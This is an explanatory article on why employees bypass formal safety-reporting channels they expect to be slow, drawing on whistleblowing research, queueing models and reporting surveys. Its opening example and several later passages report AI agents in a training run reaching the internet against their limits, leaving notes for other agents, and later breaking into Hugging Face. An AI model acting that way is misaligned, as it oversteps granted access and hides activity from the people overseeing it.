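# Why staff bypass formal safety-reporting channels they expect to be slow

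## What routes can a worker use to report a safety problem?

Organisations that run complex or hazardous systems usually designate a channel for safety reports, such as an incident queue, a hotline or a compliance office. A channel is formal if it keeps a record of reports and a named person or team must handle them. Staff who notice a problem sometimes bypass the formal channel, for example by telling a colleague or messaging a senior manager instead. They may expect the official route to be slow, to change nothing or to get them into trouble, and each of these concerns needs a different remedy.

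An engineer reading the logs of a training run at an AI company might find that an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools) has fetched a page from an outside website and left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages. The agents in the run should have no way to reach the internet. An internal team at OpenAI saw much the same thing around 26 May 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

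A worker who notices a safety problem can page the on-call team, file an incident ticket, use the company's integrity line (a hotline that accepts anonymous reports), post in a chat channel, message an executive, tell an outside evaluator, or say nothing. The details vary by company.

| Route | Is there a record? | Who must answer? | Who can act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page to the on-call team | Yes | The engineer on call | That engineer, if she has authority to stop the run |
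| Incident ticket | Yes | Whoever is working the queue | The team that owns the system |
| Integrity line | Yes | The compliance office | Leadership or a board committee, once Compliance passes the report on |
| Chat channel | A message that nobody has to track | Nobody | Any reader who happens to have authority |
| Message to an executive | A message at most | Nobody, unless company policy says otherwise | The executive |
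| Outside evaluator | Only in the evaluator's files | Nobody at the company | Nobody directly; the evaluator can ask questions or publish, within its terms |
| Silence | No | Nobody | Nobody |

It matters whether a specific person has a duty to answer a report. According to *Dealing with Interrupts*, a chapter of Google's guidance for the teams that keep its services running, the company puts a single engineer on each on-call shift, partly to avoid the bystander effect, in which each member of a group leaves the job to the others. In a chat channel with two hundred readers, no particular person has that duty. A post may reach someone who can stop the run at once, or forty people may read it and each assume that somebody else has dealt with it.

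The people who must answer a report to the integrity line are usually not the people who can act on it. Under OpenAI's policy, dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), the Compliance team reviews a safety concern with subject experts. Compliance may conclude that the appropriate people are already dealing with the decision. Otherwise it can take the matter to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body of safety leaders that makes recommendations to management) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance does not itself decide whether to stop a training run. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes the policy as the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI presses AI companies to publish their whistleblowing rules and had sent OpenAI its findings on the previous version, so it is not a wholly detached judge.

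An outside evaluator cannot switch anything off, and what it examines depends on what the company asks it to look at. After the July break-in, OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates excluded the activity that the internal team saw in May. An engineer who went to an evaluator would also take a personal risk. OpenAI's policy lets staff report to public authorities without telling the company first, but a private evaluator is not a public authority, and the policy counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

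### Operational channels and misconduct channels

The on-call pager and the integrity line are both formal channels, but they serve different purposes and run at very different speeds. People who complain that "the formal channel is slow" do not always say which one they mean.

Pages and tickets are operational channels for getting a system back into a safe working state, whoever caused the trouble. Google's *Being On-Call* says engineers typically respond to a page within 5 minutes for highly time-critical services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. These times follow from the reliability a team has promised. A service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter, so a 30-minute response to an outage would miss that target. Google measures ticket response times in hours, days or weeks. After the July break-in, OpenAI adopted response times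 similar to those for pages for its automated monitors. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after worrying agent behaviour surfaces, and it expects teams that receive a page to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Hotlines and compliance offices are channels for reporting misconduct. They investigate whether somebody broke a law or a rule, which means collecting documents, interviewing the people involved, treating the accused fairly and agreeing on discipline with a manager. For misconduct reports, OpenAI aims to acknowledge receipt within two business days and give an update within 30 days, which is about normal for the field. In NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which draws on 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations, the median time to close a case was 28 days in 2025, up from 21 the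 year before. The median for retaliation cases was 35 days. NAVEX sells reporting software and the data are its own, but no comparable dataset is as large. Closure times vary widely by location. For 2024, NAVEX put the median at 69 days for organisations based in Europe and 19 for those in North America. In 2025 the North American median rose to 26 days, while the medians for other regions fell.

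These numbers aren't directly comparable, because a paging time runs until someone starts work and a closure time runs until an investigator finishes. The engineer wants to know how soon someone will do something about the agent, and neither figure measures that. Still, the gap is far too wide to be explained by the difference in definition. Google estimates that a whole on-call incident, including the root-cause analysis, repair and written review, takes about six hours of work on average.

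Closing a case in two weeks is quick for a compliance officer, even though an on-call engineer who takes two hours to answer is slow. Someone who reports a running agent on the integrity line, because it is the one reporting channel she remembers from her induction, could wait a month, which is normal for that line. NAVEX cautions that internal reporting systems "are not emergency services". People still use them to report imminent threats to a person, an animal or property, and investigators substantiate 83% of these reports, the highest rate for any of the 24 types of report that NAVEX tracks.

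The agent in the example fits neither channel well. A misconduct investigation would have someone to investigate if a colleague knowingly left a safeguard off, but perhaps no employee did anything wrong. OpenAI's policy treats "AI safety concerns" as separate from misconduct. The company advises staff that it is often best to raise them through normal business channels, such as research and launch discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. After the July break-in, OpenAI also acknowledged that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. An engineer who cannot tell which form to fill in has a reason to skip both, however quickly reports are handled.

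### Where the choice of route falls

Much of what researchers know about how workers choose between routes comes from the study of whistleblowing, and a good deal of that work builds on a model from the American management scholars Near and Miceli. In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), they defined whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to act on them.

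The definition of whistleblowing covers reports made inside the organisation as well as outside it. But Cleary and Doyle (2016) point out in *Whistleblowing Need not Occur if Internal Voices Are Heard* that nursing research tends to reserve the term for external disclosures by people who have already exhausted the internal routes, since hospitals want staff to regard reporting errors internally as a normal part of the job. Two studies of "whistleblowing" may therefore be counting different acts.

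Near and Miceli also exclude from whistleblowing suggestions for improving legitimate practices that an employee dislikes, and they assume that the whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice herself. By this definition, the engineer's first report of a misbehaving agent is probably not whistleblowing. It comes closer if her managers know about the agent and leave it running, because Near and Miceli also count wrongful inaction. Findings about whistleblowers therefore apply imperfectly to safety reports, and least well to early, ambiguous warnings in which nobody is accused.

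Near and Miceli model whistleblowing as a sequence of four decisions. The observer decides whether what she saw is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to halt the practice, and then whether to punish the person who reported it. The choice of route is part of the observer's decision to report, which Near and Miceli frame as a yes-or-no question. But several of the factors they attach to that decision concern channels: whether the observer knows where to complain, whether she believes a complaint would work, how it might harm her personally, and whether some other action would work instead. They predict that people will go outside the organisation when internal complaints have failed, when they fear the results of complaining internally, when they think an internal complaint would be less effective, or when they do not know the internal procedure.

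That list omits delay, which enters the model indirectly, through trust. An observer who doubts that the recipient can bring about a change has less reason to report, and Near and Miceli mention "the backlog of complaints" among the things that shape her trust. They also note that the steps take time and that time is therefore an important variable, but they say little about how it works. In their account, a long queue discourages people because it makes the channel look ineffective. That is plausible, but it doesn't separate the belief that an answer will come late from the belief that no useful answer will come.

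The sequence can also repeat. Someone may report to an ombudsman, see nothing happen, and then have to decide whether to report again, now knowing how the organisation handled the first report. A worker who seems to be bypassing a channel may therefore have already reported once.

### Bypass, silence, workaround and external disclosure

A worker bypasses the formal channel when she reports a problem only by another route. The engineer does this if she messages the head of research and files nothing. If she also files a ticket, she has not bypassed the channel, even if he never looks at the ticket. She stays silent if she closes the log and does nothing more. She uses a workaround if she blocks the web address the agent used, restarts the run and tells nobody. The work then continues, but the hole the agent found is still there.

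External disclosure means telling someone outside the organisation, for instance by calling the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Workers bypass internal channels if they tell the outside body first, but often they have already reported the problem internally. Near and Miceli cite case studies in which the great majority of corporate whistleblowers went outside only after they had tried internal routes and been rebuffed and punished.

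Staff can bypass a formal channel without disobeying policy. OpenAI's policy recommends ordinary discussion for most safety concerns, which leaves no case file and obliges no named person to reply. An engineer who raises concerns about the agent in a launch meeting is following that policy while using an informal channel. Sometimes people use an informal route simply because it is friendlier. Google's list of interruptions for an imaginary engineer called Fred includes a user who contacts him directly because he is so helpful, although Fred is off ticket duty that day.

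### Delay, futility and fear

A worker who knows about a formal channel might bypass it for three main reasons. She may think that the channel works but the response will come too late (delay), that a report will change nothing however long she waits (futility), or that using the channel will hurt her (fear).

The literature has mostly dealt with the last two. Cleary and Doyle describe a "deaf effect", in which a decision-maker fails to hear bad news or ignores it, and they say hospital staff stay silent because managers do nothing about concerns or turn on the people who raise them. The overview of internal whistleblowing by IZA World of Labor, a research digest for policymakers, lists fear of consequences, an expectation that no action will follow, and unfamiliarity with the procedure as reasons employees don't report. Unfamiliarity does leave channels unused, but it is a separate problem,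 since a person cannot weigh up a route she has never heard of. The digest does recommend acknowledging reports quickly, to reassure employees that the firm takes them seriously. It treats slowness, much as Near and Miceli do, as a sign of something else.

One way to tell whether the engineer is deterred by delay, the expectation of a useless reply, or fear is to ask what would change her mind. If delay is the obstacle, a credible promise of an answer within the hour should bring her to the formal channel. That promise won't help if she expects the answer to be prompt but useless. Such replies do occur. In June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI looked into suspicious agent activity and advised that there was no need to stop the run. If she is afraid, she needs anonymity or protection, and a faster response may even alarm her. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line for employees who,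 in the company's words, "prefer not to use existing channels", which addresses fear but not delay or useless replies.

The route a worker takes instead of the formal channel is weak evidence of why she avoided it. If she ignores an anonymous hotline and posts under her own name to her whole department, she is probably not acting out of fear. If she goes straight to the one executive who can stop the run that night, a reasonable guess is that she expected the formal channel to be too slow. Going to a regulator suggests fear or a sense of futility more than concern about delay, since regulators are rarely quick.

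In practice the reasons overlap. Near and Miceli suggest that people may report only if they believe the report will be effective, so someone who thinks a complaint is pointless never gets as far as worrying about retaliation. If that is right, fear of retaliation will be hard to detect wherever many people think reporting is futile. Delay and futility are even harder to separate when the danger is tied to a deadline. Suppose that a training run ends on Friday and Compliance will take four weeks to investigate. The answer will come too late for this run, though it could still make the next one safer. An engineer who tells an interviewer that "nothing would have happened" might mean never or not before Friday, and researchers can't distinguish the two from a survey that gives her one box for both.

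## How does an expected delay change which route a person takes?

A slow channel may be a good choice when the danger is months away but a bad one when it is days away. A small model illustrates this trade-off, using invented numbers only to show which quantities matter and roughly how they interact.

Suppose that the engineer who found the misbehaving agent values each reporting route at

V = q · exp(−λd) · H − c

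Here q is the chance that whoever handles the report responds correctly, and d is the delay she expects before that response, in days. H is the harm that a correct and timely response would avoid. The burden of reporting is c, which covers her time, any awkwardness and any risk to her career, in the same units as H. The harm has the same chance of occurring on each day until it occurs, and 1/λ is the average number of days until then. The term exp(−λd) is therefore the chance that the response arrives before the harm.

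Each of the three reasons for bypass corresponds to a variable in the formula. Someone who worries about delay expects a large d, someone who thinks reporting is futile estimates that q is near zero, and someone who is afraid faces a large c.

Let H be 100 and let the harm be 5 days away on average, so that λ is 0.2. The engineer thinks the formal channel has a 0.9 chance of responding correctly, but it would take 10 days and require effort she values at 2. The chance that the harm has not occurred within 10 days is exp(−2), or about 0.135, so the formal route is worth 0.9 × 0.135 × 100 − 2, or about 10. She could instead message a senior researcher, who she thinks has only a 0.4 chance of responding correctly but would respond within half a day. The chance that the harm has not occurred by then is exp(−0.1), or about 0.905, and she values the effort of asking him at 1, so the informal route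 is worth 0.4 × 0.905 × 100 − 1, or about 35. She therefore bypasses the formal channel, even though she thinks it is more than twice as likely to respond correctly.

She would choose the formal route only if its delay fell below about 4.4 days. Halving the delay from 10 days to 5 would triple the route's value, to about 31, but she would still message the researcher. A company that halved its response time and saw no increase in reports might conclude that its staff don't care about speed, when the delay was still too long to change their choice.

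If the harm is 100 days away on average, the formal route is better, by about 79 to 39. The two routes are equal at about 12 days. So an engineer with the same opinion of both routes throughout could sensibly file a ticket about a weakness in next quarter's safety tests but send a message about an agent that is running now.

In the model, futility or fear can also outweigh speed. She would value the message more than even an instant formal answer if she gave the channel less than about a 0.37 chance of responding correctly, or if she expected using it to harm her by more than about 55.

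The value of q depends on who receives the report. Burris et al. (2022) argue that employees can take an idea to many people, that they speak up largely to get something fixed, and that they are more likely to benefit when the person they tell can act. In a field study, they found that the recipient's rank and competence both altered the effects of speaking up. This supports using a separate q for each route, although Burris et al. studied employees' job performance, not safety.

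Two of the model's simplifications matter for safety reports. The model spreads the danger evenly over time, but some harms can happen only at a particular time. If the agent can do damage only when the training run ends on day 5, a formal response on day 4 is worth 88, while one on day 6 has negative value because the engineer has taken on the burden of reporting for no benefit. The model also treats all delay as loss, but a reporter's own delay can be useful. Tom Tripp, a management professor who co-wrote a review of research on silence at work, argues in Washington State University's *Silence can be golden for whistleblowers* that people who hold back at first can check their facts, find allies and lower the risk of retaliation. He makes an exception for an office that is "literally on fire". In the model, two days of checking would be worthwhile if it raised the researcher's chance of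 responding correctly from 0.4 to 0.7, because the message would then be worth about 41.

### Why people stop after the informal step

The engineer can both message the researcher and file a ticket. The ticket then helps only if the harm doesn't occur within 10 days, the researcher gets it wrong and the formal channel gets it right. If the two handlers make mistakes independently, the chance of all three is 0.135 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 7%. Filing the ticket therefore adds about 7 in avoided harm, minus its cost of 2.

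| Route | Value if harm is 5 days away on average | Value if harm is 100 days away on average |
|---|---|---|
| Formal only | 10 | 79 |
| Informal only | 35 | 39 |
| Both | 40.5 | 86 |

When the harm is 5 days away, the ticket adds only about 5 to what the message has already achieved. This figure assumes that the two handlers make mistakes independently, which is a strong assumption because they may well consult the same expert. The assumption makes little difference here, though, because the ticket adds between about 4.8 and 6.1 however their mistakes overlap.

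Five is still more than zero, so an engineer who followed the model exactly would file the ticket. But the margin is small, and it disappears if the form takes longer than she expected or if the researcher might resent being second-guessed. If the harm at stake is 25 instead of 100, the message is still worth sending but the ticket is no longer worth filing. And if the researcher replies that he will deal with the problem, she may reasonably raise her estimate of q for the informal route, which further reduces what the ticket would add.

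Much of the value of a formal report goes to people other than the reporter. A record lets the next team recognise the same fault, and lets an investigator see that several small oddities have a common cause. H leaves out this value because it counts only the harm from this agent on this occasion. Even that harm falls mostly on other people, and it affects the engineer's decision only as far as she cares about them. A conscientious worker who isn't afraid to report can therefore still stop after the informal step, because she has already done most of the good she can see. The organisation then loses a record whose value she had no reason to consider.

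### Naor's rule and the invisible queue

Research on queues offers a more established account of when people put up with a wait. Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, imagined customers who arrive at a single service point, see how many people are already there, and either join the queue or leave. A customer who looks after her own interests joins if

R ≥ C(n + 1)/μ

A newcomer gets a reward R once she has been through the queue, and each unit of time she spends in it costs her C. There are n customers ahead of her, including the one at the counter. The server can handle an average of μ customers per unit of time, so each customer takes 1/μ on average. The newcomer's time in the queue covers those n customers and her own service, so she expects it to last (n + 1)/μ.

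If a compliance officer closes one report every two days, μ is 0.5 per day. Suppose the reward is 100 and waiting costs 10 a day. An employee with four reports ahead of hers expects hers to be closed in 10 days, at a cost of 100. She joins the queue, because Naor assumes that customers join when the cost equals the reward. With five reports ahead of hers, the expected cost is 120 and she leaves.

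In Naor's model, leaving brings neither gain nor loss, but the engineer can message the researcher instead. If that message is worth 35, the formal queue has to leave her at least that much better off, so she turns away when three reports are ahead of her. A good informal route therefore makes people less patient with the formal one, even if the formal one has not slowed down. Naor also assumes that everyone who waits gets the full reward, whereas someone who files a report may wait and then get a useless reply.

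Naor was mainly interested in the queue as a whole, which grows too long for the common good when every customer follows the rule, so he recommended a toll. But he noted that if the reward depends on how busy the system is, it may be better to pay customers to join. This may apply to safety reports, because an investigator can learn more from two reports of the same fault than from one.

The analogy fails most seriously because Naor's customer can count the people in front of her, while the engineer doesn't know how many cases the compliance office has open. The office may have good reasons not to tell her. Zohar, Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2002), writing with call centres in mind in *Adaptive Behavior of Impatient Customers in Tele-Queues*, call a queue invisible if the people in it learn nothing about its length or their remaining wait. *Optimal Queue Design* (2023) contrasts call centres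 that tell callers nothing about the queue with ride-hailing apps that show the approaching car on a map. A worker who has left a message on an integrity line usually knows as little about the wait as those callers do.

A reporter also has to decide how long to keep waiting. *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues* (Mandelbaum and Shimkin, 2000) describes rational customers who cannot see the queue and may leave before they are served. A reporter who has heard nothing may have only that silence to judge by. After two weeks, she might reasonably conclude that her report is in a long queue, or that nobody is reading it.

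### How people come to expect a delay

People who cannot see the queue have to guess the delay, d. Zohar and colleagues base their model on the hypothesis that customers' patience depends on the wait they expect, and that this expectation comes from accumulated experience. This works well for people who ring their bank every month, but most whistleblowers complain only once, according to the IZA digest. A worker's own experience may therefore consist of a single report made years ago to a compliance team that has since changed.

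Most people have to rely on stories to judge how long they will wait. Huang and Chen (2015), in *Service Systems with Experience-Based Anecdotal Reasoning Customers*, drop the usual assumption that customers know the expected wait. In their model, according to a summary by Chen's university, HKUST (2018), customers ask former clients about their experiences and decide based on those anecdotes. Delgado, van Ackere and colleagues simulate a service facility in which existing customers learn from their own visits and potential customers rely on word of mouth.

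Even true anecdotes can mislead people. Suppose the formal channel answers half of its reports in 1 day and the other half in 19, for an average that is still 10 days. An engineer who has heard from only one person would value the channel at about 72 if that person waited a day, and at almost nothing if that person waited 19. An engineer who knew the full record would value it at about 36, slightly better than messaging the researcher. As a result, one group of workers uses the channel enthusiastically and another does not use it at all, though neither has been careless with the evidence it had.

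This example also shows that an average delay can be a poor guide to a channel's value. A channel that always takes 10 days is worth about 10 to the engineer, but one that takes either 1 day or 19, which also averages 10, is worth 36, because the fast answers arrive in time to help. Once the harm has probably happened, it hardly matters whether the answer takes 19 days or 40. But people may give the longest waits more weight than this. *How Do Customers Respond to Wait Time Distributions?* (Davis et al., 2024) reports experiments in which participants were most interested in information about the longest waits, and responded to it most. If reporters behave the same way, one well-known case that took months could put them off a channel that usually answers quickly.

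A mistaken belief that the channel is slow is also hard to correct, because an engineer who holds it will avoid the channel and learn nothing more about it unless a colleague mentions getting a quick response. If she wrongly believes the channel is fast, she will discover her mistake by using it.

The third source of expectations is what people can see, such as whether the run stopped or the manager left. According to the IZA digest, employees who witness misconduct that goes unpunished are less likely to report it in future, because they think less of the channel and of the organisation's support. But much of a compliance office's work is confidential. It may deal with a report promptly and thoroughly while the reporter's colleagues see nothing change and can't tell whether anyone even opened the report.

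In *Sounds of Silence*, the management scholars Morrison and Milliken explain how such impressions spread through a workforce. They use the term "organisational silence" for when most employees keep quiet about problems they all know about, because they share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Employees form that belief together as they interpret managers' actions from limited, often second-hand information. If managers ignore a few suggestions about one policy, employees may conclude that managers ignore everything. If a critic misses a promotion, word may spread that critics get punished, whether or not the criticism was the reason. Morrison and Milliken expect these beliefs to be strongest where staff are alike, stay for a long time and depend on one another's work.

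Their argument is theoretical, but their later interviews fit it. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for an MBA. Of these, 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses, and 26 of the 34 thought that colleagues knew about the same problem and were equally uncomfortable about raising it. Some had learned to keep quiet from their own bad experiences and others from watching or listening to colleagues. One employee of an electronics firm said that everyone was frustrated with a faulty system, "but nobody in Texas is responding". His remark doesn't make clear whether he thought Texas was slow or would never respond. The sample is small and came from four classes at one university, so the study is better evidence of how people pick up their expectations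 than of how common each expectation is among workers in general.

### Do people really calculate?

Engineers don't calculate exp(−λd) before they send a message. In *Bounded Rationality in Service Systems*, Huang, Allon and Bassamboo make this criticism of Naor and his successors, who assume that customers optimise perfectly, although anecdotes and experiments suggest that customers make mistakes.

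The model holds even when people's estimates are quite imprecise. It requires only that they tend to choose the faster route when danger is close, and a rough sense of urgency is enough for that. In the 5-day example, the engineer would prefer to message the researcher even with an estimate as low as 0.15 for the chance that he responds correctly.

The problem is bigger if people don't weigh up the options at all. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. They began with interviews at a large multinational technology company. Edmondson writes in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that they interviewed more than 230 people from every level of the company, and that these people routinely held back good ideas as well as bad news. Detert and Edmondson then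 developed survey measures of five such beliefs, which helped predict silence even after they accounted for other explanations. One belief is that nobody should raise a problem without proof or a clear solution. Another is that managers feel they own current practices and will take criticism of them as a threat.

An engineer who firmly believes she needs proof keeps collecting logs instead of comparing two routes. That may do no harm if the danger is 100 days away, and Tripp would probably approve, but it could be disastrous if the danger is 5 days away. We can tell the two accounts apart by checking whether people change routes as the danger gets closer. They should if they calculate even roughly, but if they follow a fixed rule, they should behave in much the same way whatever the deadline.

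Milliken and colleagues say that their interviewees seemed to weigh expected harms against benefits, but that this framework leaves out emotion. Frightened people more readily recall things that confirm their fear, and so overestimate the chance of a bad outcome. In the model, the engineer estimates q and c independently. In practice, fear of her manager could make her overestimate how much reporting will harm her and also convince her that nobody will listen.

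Much whistleblowing research depends on surveys, which may make people look more calculating than they are. In about 60% of empirical studies, according to an estimate in the IZA digest, respondents say what they would do in an imaginary situation. Someone filling in a questionnaire has time to weigh the pros and cons, but an engineer looking at a strange log late at night may not.

Calculation could also turn into habit. Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations. They found that members of the same team or organisation tend to share implicit beliefs about speaking up, and that these beliefs help explain why people stay silent, even after accounting for how open their managers are. They suggest that people discuss such beliefs openly at first, and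 that the beliefs become automatic once nobody needs to discuss them, but their data could not show this happening over time.

If it is right, something like the model might describe how a team's habit began. One member waits three weeks for a reply, and the others hear about it and reasonably decide to message the head of research in future. New recruits copy them without learning why. The compliance office could then cut its response time to a day without changing the team's behaviour, because nobody on the team is estimating the delay any longer. Morrison and Milliken warn that it is extremely hard to restore people's faith in a system once they have begun to distrust it.

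It is unclear how far this research applies to the choice between routes, because most of it is about why people say nothing to their bosses, not why they send a message instead of filing a ticket. Someone who believes that managers resent criticism might even avoid an executive and use an anonymous hotline. The model probably fits best when a worker knows both routes, has an urgent problem and stops to think about whom to tell, and worst when a team decided years ago whom to tell.

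## Do staff avoid formal channels because they are slow, futile or dangerous?

Surveys have found for years that most people who report misconduct at work tell a manager first. Few start with a hotline, and hardly anyone starts outside the organisation. The surveys record which route people took better than they record why.

### Where people take their reports

The Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit, based *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* on a 2011 survey with more than 4,000 responses. Some 45% of US employees had seen misconduct in the previous 12 months, and roughly two-thirds of them had reported it. *Survey Shows Employees Use Internal Channels for Reporting Misconduct* (2012), a summary of the findings by the law firm Davis Polk, says that only about one in six ever reported to a regulator or another outside body. Of these, 84% had tried their company's own procedures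 first. Just 2% went outside and never told their employer. Since 16% of one-sixth is a little under 3%, most of the few who started outside never went to the company.

The Center also surveyed 2,100 employees at Fortune 500 companies in 2012. Most of those who reported misconduct went first to a supervisor or higher management, 11% contacted a hotline, and 1% went outside the company first. Later, 17% made a second report outside the company, generally because they were disappointed with the response to the first. Davis Polk cautions that the misconduct in these surveys mostly concerned the workplace environment, not financial reporting. Safety faults in a technical system resemble that misconduct even less than financial reporting does.

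The newest comparable survey, by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI, 2023), is much larger, covering 75,495 employees in 42 countries between August 2022 and January 2023. The Center is now ECI's research arm. In the median country, 72% of those who had seen misconduct reported it. The published results don't break these reports down by route, so the most recent shares by route come from earlier ECI data. According to ECI's *Stat of the Week* (2022), 45% of employees who observed misconduct told their supervisor. EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics' *Reporting of Observed Misconduct* (2022) gives a fuller set of ECI figures from November 2021. These add up to 120%, so some people must have told more than one recipient.

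Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics researcher at the University of Greenwich, describes in Board Agenda a British study in which he and a colleague used 868 cases from a whistleblowing advice line to follow people from one report to the next. In 91% of cases, people first reported the problem inside the organisation.

| Recipient | Fortune 500 employees, 2012 (first report) | ECI figures, 2021 (any report) | UK advice line (first report) |
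|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor or line manager | Most, together with higher management | 44% | 52% |
| Higher or other manager | See above | 27% | 22% |
| Hotline, compliance office or similar | 11% | 25% | 4% |
| Human resources | Not given | 24% | Not given |
| Outside the organisation | 1% | Not given | 9% |

The figures in the third row measure different things. ECI's 25% covers everyone who told an ethics or compliance department, including those who walked into the office, so it probably overstates hotline use. The 4% comes from people who had sought advice about whistleblowing, many of them because an earlier report had gone badly. The true share of first reports that go to a designated channel could be anywhere between the two, and it must vary a good deal between companies.

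Even the basic rates depend on how researchers ask. ECI gave respondents a list of 26 specific types of misconduct, and in the median country 65% had seen at least one in the past year. In a 2024 Institute of Business Ethics survey of more than 12,000 employees in 16 countries, only 25% had been aware of misconduct or illegal activity, according to The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024). Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) reports that half of witnesses don't report misconduct, well above the 28% implied by ECI's figures. Ethisphere drew on 1.2 million responses from 98 companies, so small samples don't explain the difference. A long list of examples probably reminds people of minor incidents, including ones they mentioned to a supervisor and then forgot.

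None of these surveys directly measures how often staff bypass formal channels, because the published figures don't show whether an employee who told her supervisor also filed a hotline report. In some companies supervisors are designated recipients who must log reports, so telling one is itself a formal step. The surveys show that hotlines receive a small share of reports, but not that staff avoid them.

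### The reasons people give

In the 2011 survey, more than one in three employees who had seen misconduct told nobody, mainly because they believed nothing would change. The strongest motive for reporting was the belief that the company would take corrective action. Fear of retaliation also mattered, and people whose earnings had recently risen were more likely to report.

Fear is more prominent in the latest ECI data. According to ECI's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024), 62% of employees in the median country saw at least one risk of personal harm when they considered whether to report misconduct. The most common worry, at 24%, was that the company would not keep the report confidential. The other worries ranged from 10% to 23% and included losing their job, retaliation from managers or coworkers, and being labelled a snitch.

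That ECI list is not evidence that fear has overtaken futility since 2011, because every item on it is a kind of harm. Jaclyn Jaeger's report on ECI's presentation of the same survey does include the belief that no corrective action will follow among the top reasons for silence, along with distrust of confidentiality and fear of losing one's job, but it gives no percentages to rank them. She also mentions the fear of getting someone else into trouble, which has nothing to do with speed, usefulness or the reporter's own safety. An engineer who knows that a friend misconfigured the training run might keep quiet for that reason alone, or talk to the friend without filing a report.

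If the 38% who saw no personal risk avoid formal channels, they do so for reasons other than fear for themselves. Among employees who rated their company's openness highest, 45% still cited at least one possible harm, compared with 77% where openness was weakest, so some fear seems to remain even where people trust their managers.

Staff have good reason to fear retaliation. In ECI's 2023 survey, 46% of those who reported misconduct in the median country said they suffered retaliation. But in the United States, reporting fell even as retaliation became rarer. According to ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), the share of reporters who perceived retaliation fell from 66% in 2020 to 49% in 2023. If fear were the main obstacle, more witnesses should have come forward, but the share who reported fell from 71% to 64%. Between 2017 and 2023, reporting declined for all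 21 types of misconduct in the survey, and the rate for violations of health or safety rules fell by 25%.

People who work on the road, for example at client sites, reported more often than office or remote staff (78% of the time), although 74% of those who reported said they suffered for it.

Fear may still matter despite these comparisons. The retaliation rate covers only people who reported, and those with most to fear may have stayed silent, which would lower both rates. ECI also found that, of six signs of an effective ethics programme, being able to raise concerns without fear of retaliation was associated with the highest likelihood of reporting. This is also a correlation, but it is based on a more direct measure of what people expected before deciding whether to report.

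Stated reasons are an unreliable guide to behaviour. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people, and found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people intended to blow the whistle than to whether they did.

Part of this gap may come from the method. People who answer questions about their attitudes and then about what they would do are likely to give consistent answers. Real incidents also vary more than an imaginary one. One worker may have seen a colleague pad an expense claim while another saw a manager falsify a safety test, and each had different evidence and a different boss. So if a survey found that most staff "would" use a hotline that answered within a day, the actual increase in reports would probably be smaller than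 the survey suggested.

### Why delay is hard to separate from the other reasons

Delay is not among the reasons above, so the published figures for futility may include many people whose real complaint was that reporting took too long. We can't tell how many, because the surveys had no question about delay.

A better questionnaire would replace the item about corrective action with three questions. How likely is it that anyone would act on your report? If someone did, how long would it take? How soon would they have to act for it to help?

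Even with those questions, a person who has already reported and heard nothing may not know which problem she has. Suppose she begins by thinking there is a 10% chance that nobody will ever answer. If the channel does work, replies take m days on average and are equally likely to arrive on any day until they come. After t days of silence, the chance that nobody will ever answer is

P = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 · exp(−t/m))

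After 14 days of silence, her estimate should rise from 10% to about 65% if the channel takes 5 days on average, but only to about 14% if it takes 40. She would have to wait 112 days on the slow channel to learn as much from silence as she would in 14 days on the fast one.

This calculation assumes that she knows how long replies usually take, and most reporters don't. If she believes the channel takes 5 days when it really takes 40, she will probably give up on it after two weeks. She will then tell her colleagues that the compliance office ignores reports. A survey would record her belief that reporting is futile, but not the mistake about delay that led to it.

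Delay is also hard to separate from danger. ECI says that most retaliation happens within three weeks of a report. The median case in NAVEX's data took 28 days to close in 2025, so many reporters who suffer retaliation will experience it before they learn whether anyone believes them. ECI's past research also found that people who report in more places are more likely to suffer retaliation. ECI concludes that swift action is essential because it makes further reports unnecessary. The causation could run the other way, since someone whose boss punishes her has good reason to report elsewhere. But if ECI is even partly right, a slow channel is more dangerous for the people who use it, and workers who say they are afraid may be afraid partly of the delay.

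Protecting reporters' identities can also slow investigations. NAVEX notes that investigations are generally shorter when the reporter gives her name. An investigator can phone a named reporter the same afternoon, whereas an anonymous reporter may not see a question until she logs back in to a website. An employee who withholds her name out of fear therefore accepts a slower investigation, but a company that encourages names to speed up investigations may deter her from reporting at all.

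In ECI's American data, being ignored by other employees and being ignored by a supervisor are among the most common forms of retaliation, each reported by about a quarter of those affected. Employees can't always easily tell whether a supervisor is ignoring them as punishment or is too busy to reply.

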